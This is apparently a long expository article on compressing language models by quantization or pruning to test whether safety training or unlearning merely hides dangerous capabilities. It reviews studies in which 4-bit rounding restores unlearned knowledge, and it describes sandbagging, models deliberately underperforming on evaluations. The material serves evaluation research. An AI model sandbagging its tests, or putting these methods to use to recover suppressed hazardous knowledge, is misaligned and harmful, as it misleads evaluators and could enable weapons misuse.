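# Compressing a language model to test for capabilities hidden by safety training

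## What the test does and what it assumes

A compression test checks whether a language model still has an ability that safety training seems to have removed. An evaluator damages the model by a known amount, either by rounding the numbers that make it up or by deleting some of them, and then checks whether the missing behaviour returns. Engineers routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, but in this test the purpose is to damage the model.

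The method addresses a common problem in testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. A developer might ask the model several hundred questions on the biology behind weapons and find that it scores badly. The model may lack the knowledge, or its safety training, which is meant to stop harmful outputs, may be keeping it from revealing what it knows. The difference matters after release, because a user with the right prompt, or with a copy of the model and some technical skill, may be able to bring back hidden knowledge.

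Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds through prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. Nobody can search all the prompts, because there are more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than particles in the known universe. Evaluators can raise a score with better prompts, outside tools, or many attempts with the best one kept. Methods for getting a model to show the full extent of a capability are called elicitation. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. Even so, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a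 survey of research priorities in AI safety, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and it lists methods for inferring suppressed capabilities among the open research problems.

Che and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, before and after training designed to erase its knowledge of hazardous biology. Its score on a set of multiple-choice questions about the subject fell from 70% to 24%, about what guessing would give. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised the score to only 38%, so an evaluator using prompts alone would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. But the best attack that altered the model itself raised the score to 71%.

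### What safety training changes

A language model has billions of weights, which are numbers multiplied and combined with its input to compute a probability for each possible next token. Pretraining sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to better predict a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller dataset, usually with much smaller adjustments. Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with responses that decline them.

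Unlearning has a more ambitious aim, which is to remove specific knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the standard definition. The developer divides the training data into a forget set and a retain set, and wants a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set only. Retraining from scratch would achieve this but usually costs too much, so the developer fine-tunes the existing model to minimize

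L_forget + α · L_retain

where the first term penalizes the model for reproducing the forget set, the second penalizes it for getting worse on the retain set, and α sets the balance between them. Both terms depend on the model's outputs. Nothing in the formula requires the knowledge to leave the weights, and a change that merely blocks the output can satisfy it just as well.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning often takes that easier route. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with toy models whose abilities they knew exactly. In one case they built a model that counted how often a certain letter appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. The two counts always differed by the same amount in the fine-tuning examples, so a model could get them right by running its old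 counter and adding a constant, without learning to count the new letter. Across their experiments, fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying ability and typically added a thin transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. These toy models are very different from a chatbot that declines to discuss pathogens, and the result does not establish that every refusal is a wrapper. But it clearly illustrates suppression, a change that stops a capability from showing while leaving it in the weights.

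### Capability and propensity

Researchers define "capability" differently. Jain and colleagues say a model has a capability if a linear readout from one of its layers gives the right answer for every input in some domain, whether or not that answer reaches the output. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (nudging the model's internal activity while it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. The second definition is more useful for questions of misuse, since knowledge that nobody can extract does little harm. Here, a capability is therefore something a model can do under some input or small change, whether or not it normally does it.

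Propensity is what a model tends to do when asked in the ordinary way. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. Skill at offensive hacking is a capability, while a tendency to use one's capabilities harmfully is a propensity. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a simulation that casts models as criminals, two Claude models carried out individual steps almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity to do excessive harm. When questioned afterwards under stronger framing, both refused at high rates, so the refusals did not reveal this difference. *PropensityBench* (2025) similarly found, across a larger group of models, that general ability was a poor guide to how readily a model took unsafe actions.

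In a compression test, the evaluator infers a model's capabilities from its behaviour, and must do so carefully. If a compressed model stops refusing questions about nerve agents, its propensity to answer has changed, but the evaluator can only find out whether it can give correct chemistry by checking the answers.

### Rounding weights and deleting them

Quantization means storing weights at lower precision by rounding them to a small set of values. Zhang and colleagues write the basic operation as

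Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here w is a group of weights that the software rounds together, N is the number of bits per weight, and Δ is the step size, the distance between neighbouring permitted values. The weight with the largest absolute value sets the step size for the whole group. For example, if the weights are −0.80, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, the step size is 0.80/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits and 0.80/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits.

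| Original weight | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.33 | 0.33125 | 0.30 |
| 0.12 | 0.11875 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.0375 | 0 |

At 8 bits, rounding shifts each weight by at most about 0.003. At 4 bits, the step is sixteen times wider, so rounding can shift a weight by as much as 0.05, and the smallest of the four weights rounds to zero. Rounding may also erase a fine-tuning change smaller than the step, which is how it can reverse some unlearning.

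Pruning sets selected weights to zero by multiplying the weights by a mask, a list with a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to remove. It can also remove larger units, such as neurons, attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) or whole layers. How the evaluator chooses the mask matters most for a compression test. Untargeted pruning by size removes the weights closest to zero. Removing half of the four weights above this way gives the mask (1, 1, 0, 0), which leaves −0.80 and 0.33. Targeted pruning removes weights according to their effect on a particular behaviour. If experiments showed that the second weight contributed most to refusals, the mask would be (1, 0, 1, 1), which removes 0.33 but keeps the two smaller weights.

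Many practical methods fall somewhere between these. Wanda, a common pruning method, ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal that reaches it, measured by running sample texts through the model. Some quantization methods also use sample texts, to determine which rounding errors matter. These samples, called calibration data, influence what the compressed model keeps. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) used 128 segments of 512 tokens from a general text collection. Calibration data of that kind is meant to preserve the model as a whole. An evaluator who calibrated on harmful requests and refusals would be closer to doing targeted pruning, whatever the method is called.

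Which weights are removed can matter far more than how many. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) studies pruning for the opposite purpose, to remove unsafe outputs. It reports that a single pass that deleted 3% of the parameters uniformly cut a Mistral model's utility score from 8.07 to 2.70 for a modest gain in safety, while removing weights in repeated small rounds gave a much better trade-off. Jain and colleagues restored a toy model's earlier skill by deleting a few weights or neurons. Targeted pruning is more precise, but its results call for more suspicion because the evaluator chose the weights by looking at the behaviour being tested.

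### Why a hidden skill might reappear

The reasoning behind the test fits in one line of arithmetic. What follows is a toy model, with invented numbers, and it sets aside the points that a model can score by guessing:

score = ability × (1 − suppression)

Ability is the share of questions the model would answer correctly if nothing suppressed its answers. Suppression is the share of those correct answers that safety training blocks. If ability is 0.80 and suppression is 0.75, the evaluator sees a score of 0.80 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.20 and might well mistake the model for a weak one.

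Suppose compression lowers the model's ability to 0.70 and suppression to 0.30. The score rises to 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, more than twice what it was, even though the model has become worse at the subject. If suppression falls to 0.30 but ability also falls to 0.30, the score is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, too small a rise to reveal the hidden ability. With suppression at 0.30, the score rises only if ability stays above roughly 0.29.

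If compression removes an equal fraction of the suppression and the skill, the score in this example can rise slightly, peaking at about 0.27 when both have lost a third. It falls below its starting point once both have lost more than two thirds. On a real test of a few hundred questions, a rise that small would be hard to tell from noise. So the method produces a rise worth acting on only when compression removes a larger fraction of the suppression than of the skill.

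The test assumes that compression damages the suppression before the skill it hides. This is plausible because pretraining builds a skill over an enormous amount of text, while safety training comes late, adjusts the weights slightly and, on the wrapper account, may depend on only a few of them. The argument is far from conclusive, though. A refusal is a short, stereotyped response that a model may have learned from many thousands of examples, whereas a dangerous skill may depend on a long chain of uncommon facts, each of which has to survive the damage. Wang and Bagci applied seven kinds of damage to eight models and found that different abilities declined at markedly different rates, which supports the premise that behaviours differ in fragility. But they measured ordinary skills with no suppression involved, so experiments on suppressed models are needed to show whether a refusal or a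 block created by unlearning fails before the knowledge it covers.

### What makes a rise evidence

In the toy model, a higher score after compression would prove that a capability had been suppressed, because a model with an ability of 0.20 and nothing suppressed scores 0.20 and can only get worse when damaged. On real tests, scores can rise for other reasons. For example, a model that declines every question on a four-option test scores zero, but if compression makes it pick letters at random, it will score about 25% without knowing any of the answers.

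A rise in score is therefore evidence of a hidden capability only if it is more likely when the capability is hidden than when it is not, and the more likely it is, the stronger the evidence. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that compression raises the score in 60 of 100 models known to hide a skill and in 20 of 100 that never learned it. An evaluator who put the chance of a hidden skill at 50% before the test should raise it to 75% after seeing a rise. If scores also rose in 50 of the 100 models that never learned the skill, the chance would be only 55%, so a rise would be almost no evidence. With the original figures, seeing no rise would lower the chance from 50% to about 33%, which is still far too high to declare a model safe.

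This view also explains why anyone would damage a model instead of training it. Further training is a powerful way to elicit capabilities. Che and colleagues found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. But their fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, and a model that improves at biology after training on them may have learned something new. The same problem can occur with far less data. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single correct demonstration of a test task. This restored full performance in every model that was underperforming by design, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. Rounding or deleting weights gives a model no worked answers or new facts about the subject, so it can't improve by learning them. Its score could still rise for other reasons that don't reflect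 a hidden capability, including the guessing just described.

### Three kinds of suppression, and access to the weights

Researchers have studied compression in connection with unlearning, refusal and sandbagging, and models fail capability tests differently in each case. An unlearned model typically gives wrong answers or scores near chance. The natural comparison is a model trained without the knowledge in question, since successful unlearning should produce something similar. A refusing model openly declines to answer, so it is unclear what it would have said.

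Sandbagging means scoring below one's real ability on an evaluation, on purpose or by design. It is the hardest of these to detect, because the wrong answers can look like a weaker model's. To study it, researchers build password-locked models, which underperform unless the prompt contains a set phrase. With the phrase, the experimenter can measure the real ability and knows what a detection method ought to find. Taylor and colleagues required their sandbagging models to do at least 10 percentage points better with the password on at least one task. They then gave five models, some sandbagging and some honest, to a team that did not know which was which. The team classified one of the five correctly using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal activity, and two of the five once it could also train them. Other experimenters had already tried to expose hidden abilities by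 adding random noise to a model's weights, a method closely related to compression. The categories are also not sharply separated. Taylor and colleagues note that developers could instil sandbagging by accident, through shallow unlearning, or through training that removes explicit refusals and leaves quiet underperformance in their place.

Every version of the test requires altering the model's weights. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model by downloading it and rounding the weights. An outside evaluator who can use a closed model only through a chat window or a paid API cannot run the test. Developers have a partial substitute in a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a version and says that outside evaluators may test the model with harmlessness training, without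 it, or both. An evaluator with a good helpful-only version can answer most questions about refusal directly and has little reason to compress the model. A helpful-only version is less useful for detecting sandbagging, which can persist without refusal training.

Under the European code, developers should give evaluation teams suitable access to a model's activations and gradients, and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The code also lists fine-tuning as a technique for drawing out a model's abilities. It does not mention rounding or pruning, so an outside team would probably have to negotiate to run a compression test on a closed model, or ask the developer to do the compressing.

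## Which abilities compression damages first

Compression harms every model, including one with no hidden capabilities. An evaluator needs to know what this ordinary damage looks like before interpreting whether a score rises after compression. The order of the losses matters most, because the test can reveal a hidden capability only if compression removes the suppression before it removes the capability.

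### Recalling a fact and reading one

Jin, Clement and colleagues gave an early answer in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023). They distinguished between recalling something from pretraining to answer a question and using information in the prompt. They pruned six models from three families, the largest with 33 billion weights, without retraining them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

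Their tasks relied on recall to different degrees. In the closed-book task, the model answered a factual question without help. In the open-book task, it also received a passage containing the answer. Since a model could ignore the passage and answer from memory, another task used a passage with a made-up answer that contradicted the facts, and only the made-up answer counted as correct. Facts from pretraining couldn't help with the last task, in which the model saw 32 short, labeled lists of numbers and had to label a new one.

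For each task, Jin and colleagues found the highest sparsity (the share of weights removed) that kept average accuracy across four of the models within 5% of its original value. For closed-book questions, this was 30% on one dataset and 40% on another. It rose to 50% and 60% when the prompt contained the answer. It was 70% for the contradictory passages and 60% to 70% for the labelling tasks. A model could still use information from a passage in its prompt after its recall of facts had noticeably declined.

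They found the same order when they compared large models with smaller ones that had been pretrained separately. They conjecture that storing independent facts takes a number of weights proportional to the number of facts, while learning from a prompt may need only a small shared set of weights.

Quantization slightly weakens a model's ability to use information in its prompt. In one experiment in *Compress and Forget* (2026), the prompt changed an item's value repeatedly, and models had to report the latest one. They gave an outdated value in 21.5% of trials at 16 bits and 24.6% at 4 bits.

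### Knowledge kept, reasoning lost

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), which compares seven compression methods, seems to suggest the opposite. Its main tests used versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They measured retention, the compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's.

The knowledge score averages results from multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions across academic subjects. The multilingual score combines exam questions in 14 languages with a test of social bias. The reasoning score covers two sets of maths problems and graduate-level science questions. The table shows retention after Wanda removed half the weights, and after GPTQ, a common quantization method, rounded the original weights to 4 bits.

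| Model and compression | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, half the weights pruned | 84% | 68% | 40% | 73% |
| LLaMA, rounded to 4 bits | 100% | 90% | 81% | 89% |
| Qwen, half the weights pruned | 90% | 93% | 79% | 84% |
| Qwen, rounded to 4 bits | 99% | 96% | 99% | 91% |

On LLaMA, knowledge clearly outlasted reasoning. The gap was much smaller on Qwen, whose multilingual score held up slightly better than its knowledge score. The instruction-following figures are the least certain because they come from a single test of 300 prompts. For the pruned LLaMA, the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 94%.

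### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams probably reached conflicting results because they measured different things under similar names. The pruning methods can't explain the conflict, since both teams used Wanda and a similar method called SparseGPT.

Part of the difference comes from guessing, which earns about 25% on four-option questions. Pruning half of LLaMA's weights with Wanda lowered its MMLU score from 61.4% to 40.6%, which counts as 66% retention. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers retention to 43%. A stricter pruning pattern, which removes two of every four neighbouring weights, lowered the score to 27.6%, which is barely better than guessing but still counts as 45% retention.

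Applying the same correction to all five tests behind the knowledge score lowers the 84% in the table to about 72%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The same pruned model kept only 25% of its original score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where guessing doesn't help.

The form of the answer probably matters too. Jin and colleagues required a model to produce a name or a date unaided, whereas *UNICOMP* only required it to prefer the right option to the wrong ones, which a model may still manage when its recall is weaker. The tasks compared with factual recall also differ in length. Copying an answer out of a passage takes a few tokens, while a maths solution can take hundreds, and one early mistake can make the final answer wrong. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small quantization errors may build up over a long chain of reasoning.

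*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check, because it tested unaided recall and hard maths on the same newer model. The model was a 70-billion-weight Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. When pruned with SparseGPT, it answered 14% of closed-book questions exactly at 30% sparsity, but only 6% at 40%. Its score on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, held up longer, falling from 57% at 40% sparsity to 27% at 50% and zero at 60%. At 60% sparsity, it still answered 96% of simple questions about timetables correctly.

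This supports the order Jin and colleagues found, with hard reasoning failing soon after recall. But the evidence is thin, because the test used only 100 closed-book questions and 30 competition problems, with one run at each level of sparsity. The closed-book questions also required the model to combine several facts, so they didn't test recall alone.

The age and training of the models may still play a part, since Jin and colleagues used older models that had only been through pretraining. But the results are compatible if compression easily damages unaided recall and long derivations, while mostly leaving intact the ability to recognize a correct option or use a short passage. Dangerous skills often require unaided recall or long derivations. Someone who wants to make a toxin needs the model to produce the steps, and a multiple-choice test may wrongly suggest that this ability survived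 compression.

### Removing whole layers

The pruning in these studies deleted individual weights. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) instead deleted between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small instruction-tuned models, each with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They tracked abilities including maths, knowledge, instruction following and function calling (writing a correctly formed request to an outside tool).

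The damage was severe and uneven. Removing 2 of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B cut its function-calling score from 54% to zero. Across the four models, function calling kept at most 5% of its original score and maths at most 7%, while instruction following kept between 20% and 66%. Knowledge kept 57% to 87%, but after a correction for guessing, the range was from zero on Llama to 68% on SmolLM2.

Many of Llama's and Qwen's failures were formatting errors. After pruning, Llama produced a machine-readable function call in only 6% of cases, and Qwen never did. Their scores therefore don't measure whether they could still choose the right tool.

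Dhoka and colleagues then briefly retrained the damaged models on a mixture of tasks, using answers written by the undamaged versions. The table gives the share of the original score at each stage.

| Model | Function calling: after pruning | After 1M tokens of retraining | After 4.48M tokens | Maths: after pruning | After 1M tokens of retraining | After 4.48M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
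| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 88% | 90% | 7% | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 54% | 62% | 0% | 21% | 29% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 93% | 77% | 6% | 15% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4% | 97% | 98% | 2% | 21% | 37% |

Function calling came back quickly with retraining, as expected if pruning had mainly broken the format. But the retraining data included function calls, and its maths problems came from the training portion of the dataset used for the test, so the models may have relearned these skills instead of recovering them. An evaluator who repaired a compressed model this way would bring back that uncertainty, which compression is supposed to avoid.

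### Text learned word for word

Some hazardous knowledge depends on exact details, and testing verbatim memory is one way to study how well such details survive compression. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) used the Pythia models, whose developers have published the training text and lists of passages that each model can reproduce. Sasi gave a model the first 32 tokens of such a passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Sasi measured general ability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts unfamiliar text.

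Almost nothing changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the largest model, with one billion weights, reproduced 59.6% of the passages, down from 83.0%, so it kept 72% of its memorized text. Its perplexity rose only from 7.58 to 7.90, which Sasi counts as keeping 96% of its general ability. The 410-million-weight model kept 27% of its memorized text and 58% of its general ability, and the 160-million-weight model kept 39% of its text and 71% of its ability. A second, unrelated rounding method produced the same pattern in the two larger models.

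The comparison exaggerates the difference, because one wrong token is enough to fail an exact match. If a model had an independent 99% chance of getting each token right, it would get all 32 right only 72% of the time. So a very small rise in errors could account for the whole loss in the largest model. Sasi also did not test performance on real tasks, and perplexity is a poor substitute for it.

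The 410-million-weight model gives better evidence of forgetting. Rounding its weights to 4 bits cut the average number of tokens it reproduced before its first mistake from about 28 to about 12. An experiment in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) supports the same conclusion. Small models trained on random number sequences lost them under quantization far sooner than similar models lost sequences that followed a rule.

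### What the calibration data protects

Many compression methods try to keep each layer's output close to what it was before. For a layer with weights W, they look for compressed weights Ŵ that make this error small:

‖WX − ŴX‖²

Here X is the set of signals that reach the layer when the model processes the calibration data. If a weight has no effect on those texts, removing it does no harm by this measure, even if the weight matters for other texts. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) explains that quantization methods use the texts to set the range and other details of the rounding. Poorly chosen texts can do more damage in pruning, because they can lead the method to delete the weights behind a skill altogether.

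Von Rad and colleagues tested the effect of calibration data by replacing the usual general web text with maths and science questions. After SparseGPT removed half of LLaMA's weights, the model solved 55% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 37% when they calibrated on web text. Its MMLU score also rose, from 48% to 57%. So the calibration data partly caused the heavy loss of reasoning in their main results.

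The same change did little to improve reasoning in quantized models. In Qwen rounded to 4 bits, it also lowered the score on a test of everyday sentence completion from 80% to 55%.

In a compression test, calibrating on general web text therefore does little to protect a specialized skill. An evaluator could instead calibrate on ordinary writing about the subject, hoping that compression would then remove the suppression before the skill. This is plausible but untested in these studies. The text would have to be varied and separate from the test questions. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) concludes that text of any one level of predictability cannot preserve every ability, and recommends mixing predictable and surprising samples.

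Plain rounding and pruning by size need no calibration data, so there is none to choose. But pruning by size usually does more damage than pruning with calibration data for the same number of deleted weights.

### Consequences for a compression test

Compression can destroy a skill before it removes the effect of the training that suppresses it. The toy model from the previous section started with an ability of 0.80 and a score of 0.20. If the hidden skill were as fragile as LLaMA's school maths, pruning half the weights would cut the model's ability to about 0.20. Even if pruning also removed all the suppression, the score would still be about 0.20, and the evaluator would see no change.

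Compression may damage reasoning before it damages safety behavior. Pruning half of LLaMA's weights with Wanda left its combined safety score, which includes refusing to help with misuse, at 101% of the original, while reasoning fell to 40%. The safety score may have held up partly because a badly damaged model is less able to give harmful help. Qwen's safety score fell to 77%, so the order depends on the model.

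Damage to instruction following can also look like a change in willingness. If a model writes a broken function call when asked to scan a network for weaknesses, a simple scoring program may give this failure the same zero as a refusal. A model that has stopped behaving like an assistant may instead continue the text of a harmful request, and a program that looks only for refusal phrases would count that as agreeing to help.

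In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025), removing 40% of the neurons in certain layers of an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B lowered its instruction-following score from 36.4% to 14.6%. The base version, without instruction training, scored 15.2% after the same pruning. The pruning had erased the gains from fine-tuning, which is roughly the effect a compression test is meant to have on safety training. But the model's MMLU score also fell to 26%, about what guessing would give, and its GSM8K score fell from 34% to under 2%, so little of any hidden capability would have been left to detect.

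Compression can raise some scores even when no ability was hidden. Jin and colleagues saw one model's accuracy on the task with contradictory passages improve by 9.7% after pruning. Martra found that pruning base models raised their very low instruction-following scores, from 9% to 13% in the larger model. In the smaller model, a truthfulness score based on the probability assigned to true statements rose from 38% to 47% as pruning increased. A stricter score, based on choosing the single correct answer, barely changed. Martra attributes most of the rise in the first truthfulness score to the damaged model spreading its probability more evenly across the options.

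An average score can hide this uneven damage. When Zhang, Kwek and colleagues removed 40% of the weights from a 70-billion-weight model, its average score on three reasoning tests fell only from 81% to 77%, but its share of exact answers to closed-book questions fell from 13% to 6%. An evaluator who checked only the average would think the model was almost intact, and might then conclude from a low recall score that the original model never had the knowledge.

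It is just as easy to miss that a compressed model has lost the ability to write answers in the required form. The pruned SmolLM2 kept 87% of its knowledge score but only 5% of its function-calling score. The knowledge test compared the probabilities of the answer letters, so the model never had to write an answer. Evaluators can catch such losses by testing the relevant kinds of task separately and by comparing the original and compressed models question by question.

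## Why rounding the weights can undo unlearning

The clearest cases of compression restoring something a model seemed to have lost come from unlearning. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues took models that had apparently forgotten a set of novels or news articles, rounded their weights to 4 bits, and found that much of the material came back. They saw this as a deployment problem, because a developer could test an unlearned model, find nothing wrong, and then ship a rounded copy that had regained the material.

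### Forgetting the news and Harry Potter

The experiment used MUSE, a public unlearning benchmark with two sets of text. One consists of BBC news articles from after August 2023. The other consists of the Harry Potter novels, which the model must forget, and pages from a fan wiki, which it must remember. For each set, MUSE provides an original model fine-tuned on all the text and a never-taught model fine-tuned only on the text to be remembered.

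Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods, built from two basic techniques. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that each step makes the forgotten text less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does much the same but uses the original model as a reference point. It minimizes

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p/p₀))

where p is the probability the model now gives a passage, p₀ is the probability the original gave it, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is 0.1. The two techniques differ in how hard they push log p down. Gradient ascent pushes with a constant strength of 1, however improbable the passage has become. NPO pushes with strength 2σ(β · log(p/p₀)), which starts at 1 and fades. By the time log(p/p₀) reaches −20, it has dropped to about 0.24.

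Each technique came in three versions: alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set.

The table gives three of their measures, each from 0 to 100. The copying score measures how much the model's continuation overlaps with the real text when it is given the start of a forgotten passage. The other two scores measure how much its answers to questions about the forgotten or retained text overlap with the correct answers. The unlearned model in the table is the one trained with both gradient ascent and training on the retain set.

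| Model | News: copying | News: forgotten facts | News: retained facts | Books: copying | Books: forgotten facts | Books: retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Original, 8 bits | 40.8 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 99.0 | 45.1 | 65.7 |
| Original, 4 bits | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Never taught, full precision | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
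| Never taught, 4 bits | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
| Unlearned, full precision | 0.0 | 28.9 | 34.2 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 44.2 |
| Unlearned, 8 bits | 0.0 | 26.9 | 33.6 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 43.7 |
| Unlearned, 4 bits | 25.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 | 17.9 | 33.7 | 51.9 |

Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on the unlearned model. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, a 2025 paper on a different unlearning method, repeated the test and also found 8-bit rounding ineffective at undoing the unlearning.

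Rounding the unlearned model's weights to 4 bits raised its score on the news it was meant to forget from 28.9 to 50.1. That is close to the rounded original model's 54.4 and well above the 36.0 of a rounded model that was never taught this news. The unlearned model's score on the news it was meant to retain also rose, from 34.2 to 47.7, although rounding normally lowers that score, as it did in the other two models. Rounding therefore seems to have reversed both the forgetting and the collateral damage from unlearning.

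The baseline for copying is the never-taught model's score of about 20, not zero, because any fluent continuation of a news story shares some words with the true one. A rise from zero to 20 is therefore no evidence that an unlearned model retained anything. In the Harry Potter test, this unlearned model recovered many of the answers about the novels but very little of their wording. It reached only 17.9 for copying, against 13.6 for the rounded never-taught model and 85.3 for the rounded original.

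Rounding recovered far more of the wording when the model had been unlearned with another method, gradient ascent with the penalty on changed predictions. Its score for copying Harry Potter rose from 13.0 to 75.6.

The type of rounding made little difference. On the news articles, Zhang and colleagues also tried GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use calibration data. For gradient ascent with the penalty, the copying score was 33.2 with GPTQ, 33.7 with AWQ and 33.8 with plain rounding. The researchers point out that the calibration data is general, so it doesn't direct either method to preserve the unlearning.

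They also tested knowledge of famous people, which models pick up in pretraining. This check is useful because the MUSE models had learned the news and novels in a short round of fine-tuning, while dangerous knowledge is more likely to come from pretraining. Rounding to 4 bits raised the gradient-ascent model's score on direct questions from 27.6 to 49.3. The original model scored 76.4 at full precision. The NPO model's score rose only from 36.1 to 42.7.

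In the same test, one model had learned to say it did not know the answer. After rounding, its score on direct questions rose from 25.7 to 47.3, while its score on filling in blanks fell from 76.6 to 66.6. The training had barely affected the fill-in-the-blank task, so rounding had little to restore there and lowered the score, as it usually does.

### What 21% and 83% measure

Zhang and colleagues summarize their results by saying that unlearned models with a constraint on the retain set kept 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Their worked example is a rise from 13% to 89% in copying Harry Potter. These percentages come from different denominators:

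13.0 / 99.8 = 13%, and 75.6 / 85.3 = 89%

The first figure compares the unlearned model with the original at full precision, and the second compares it with the rounded original, which has also lost some of the text. If both figures used the full-precision original as the baseline, the rise would be from 13% to 76%.

The choice of baseline matters even more for the news articles. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report an average rise from 13% to 54% there. Dividing the four constrained methods' copying scores by the full-precision original's 58.4 gives the same figures. Dividing the 4-bit scores by the rounded original's 34.2 instead raises the 54% to 92%.

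Either denominator can be reasonable. The 54% measures how much of the original performance came back, and the 92% measures how closely the rounded unlearned model matches the rounded original. But both make the recovery look larger than it is, because even the rounded never-taught model would score 32% on the first scale and 54% on the second.

The scores behind these percentages also vary. For the same method and text, Zhang and colleagues give the full-precision copying score as 13.0 in their main results and 23.8 in a later comparison, though both list 75.6 after rounding. When Mishra and Mehreen (2026) repeated part of the news experiment in *QUAIL*, their original model scored 42.2 for copying at 16 bits, far below Zhang and colleagues' 58.4. Rounding still raised the unlearned model's scores in their test, from 0 to 24.4 for copying and from 24.3 to 49.5 on forgotten facts, so the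 main finding doesn't depend on these discrepancies.

### Why plain gradient ascent stays at zero

After unlearning by gradient ascent without any constraint, the model scored zero at every precision on the material it was meant to forget, but it also scored zero on the material it was meant to keep. As Zhang and colleagues explain, nothing in the method protects the model's general ability, and the model stopped giving useful answers about anything. The test therefore can't show whether the novels are still in its weights.

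Some broken models recover after rounding, though. They also tested RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the forgotten subject. At full precision, their RMU model scored zero on retained Harry Potter facts, like the gradient-ascent model. After rounding to 4 bits, it scored 41.8 on retained facts and 29.3 on forgotten ones. Mishra and Mehreen saw a similar jump on news, where a model's score on retained facts rose from 0.7 to 49.0.

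Models that score zero on everything after unlearning can be damaged in very different ways. Plain gradient ascent keeps changing the weights at full strength with nothing to limit it, and its changes may have become too large for rounding to undo. Plain NPO makes weaker updates as unlearning proceeds, and its model partly recovered on the news articles after rounding, scoring 25.4 on the facts it was meant to forget and 27.9 on those it was meant to retain.

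### The rounding-interval account

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Developers want to keep the rest of the model intact, so they use a low learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step) and penalize changes on the retain set. The MUSE experiments used a rate of 0.00001, whereas Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003.

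Rounding sends every weight in an interval to the same permitted value. With step size Δ, the interval around the value iΔ is

[(i − ½)Δ, (i + ½)Δ)

If a weight stays in the same interval after unlearning, rounding erases the change. In the paper's example, the largest weight in a group is 200. At 4 bits the step is 200/8 = 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to zero. At 8 bits the step is 200/128 = 1.5625, so only weights between −0.78 and 0.78 do. A weight that starts at zero must move by 12.5 to change its 4-bit value but only by 0.78 to change its 8-bit value.

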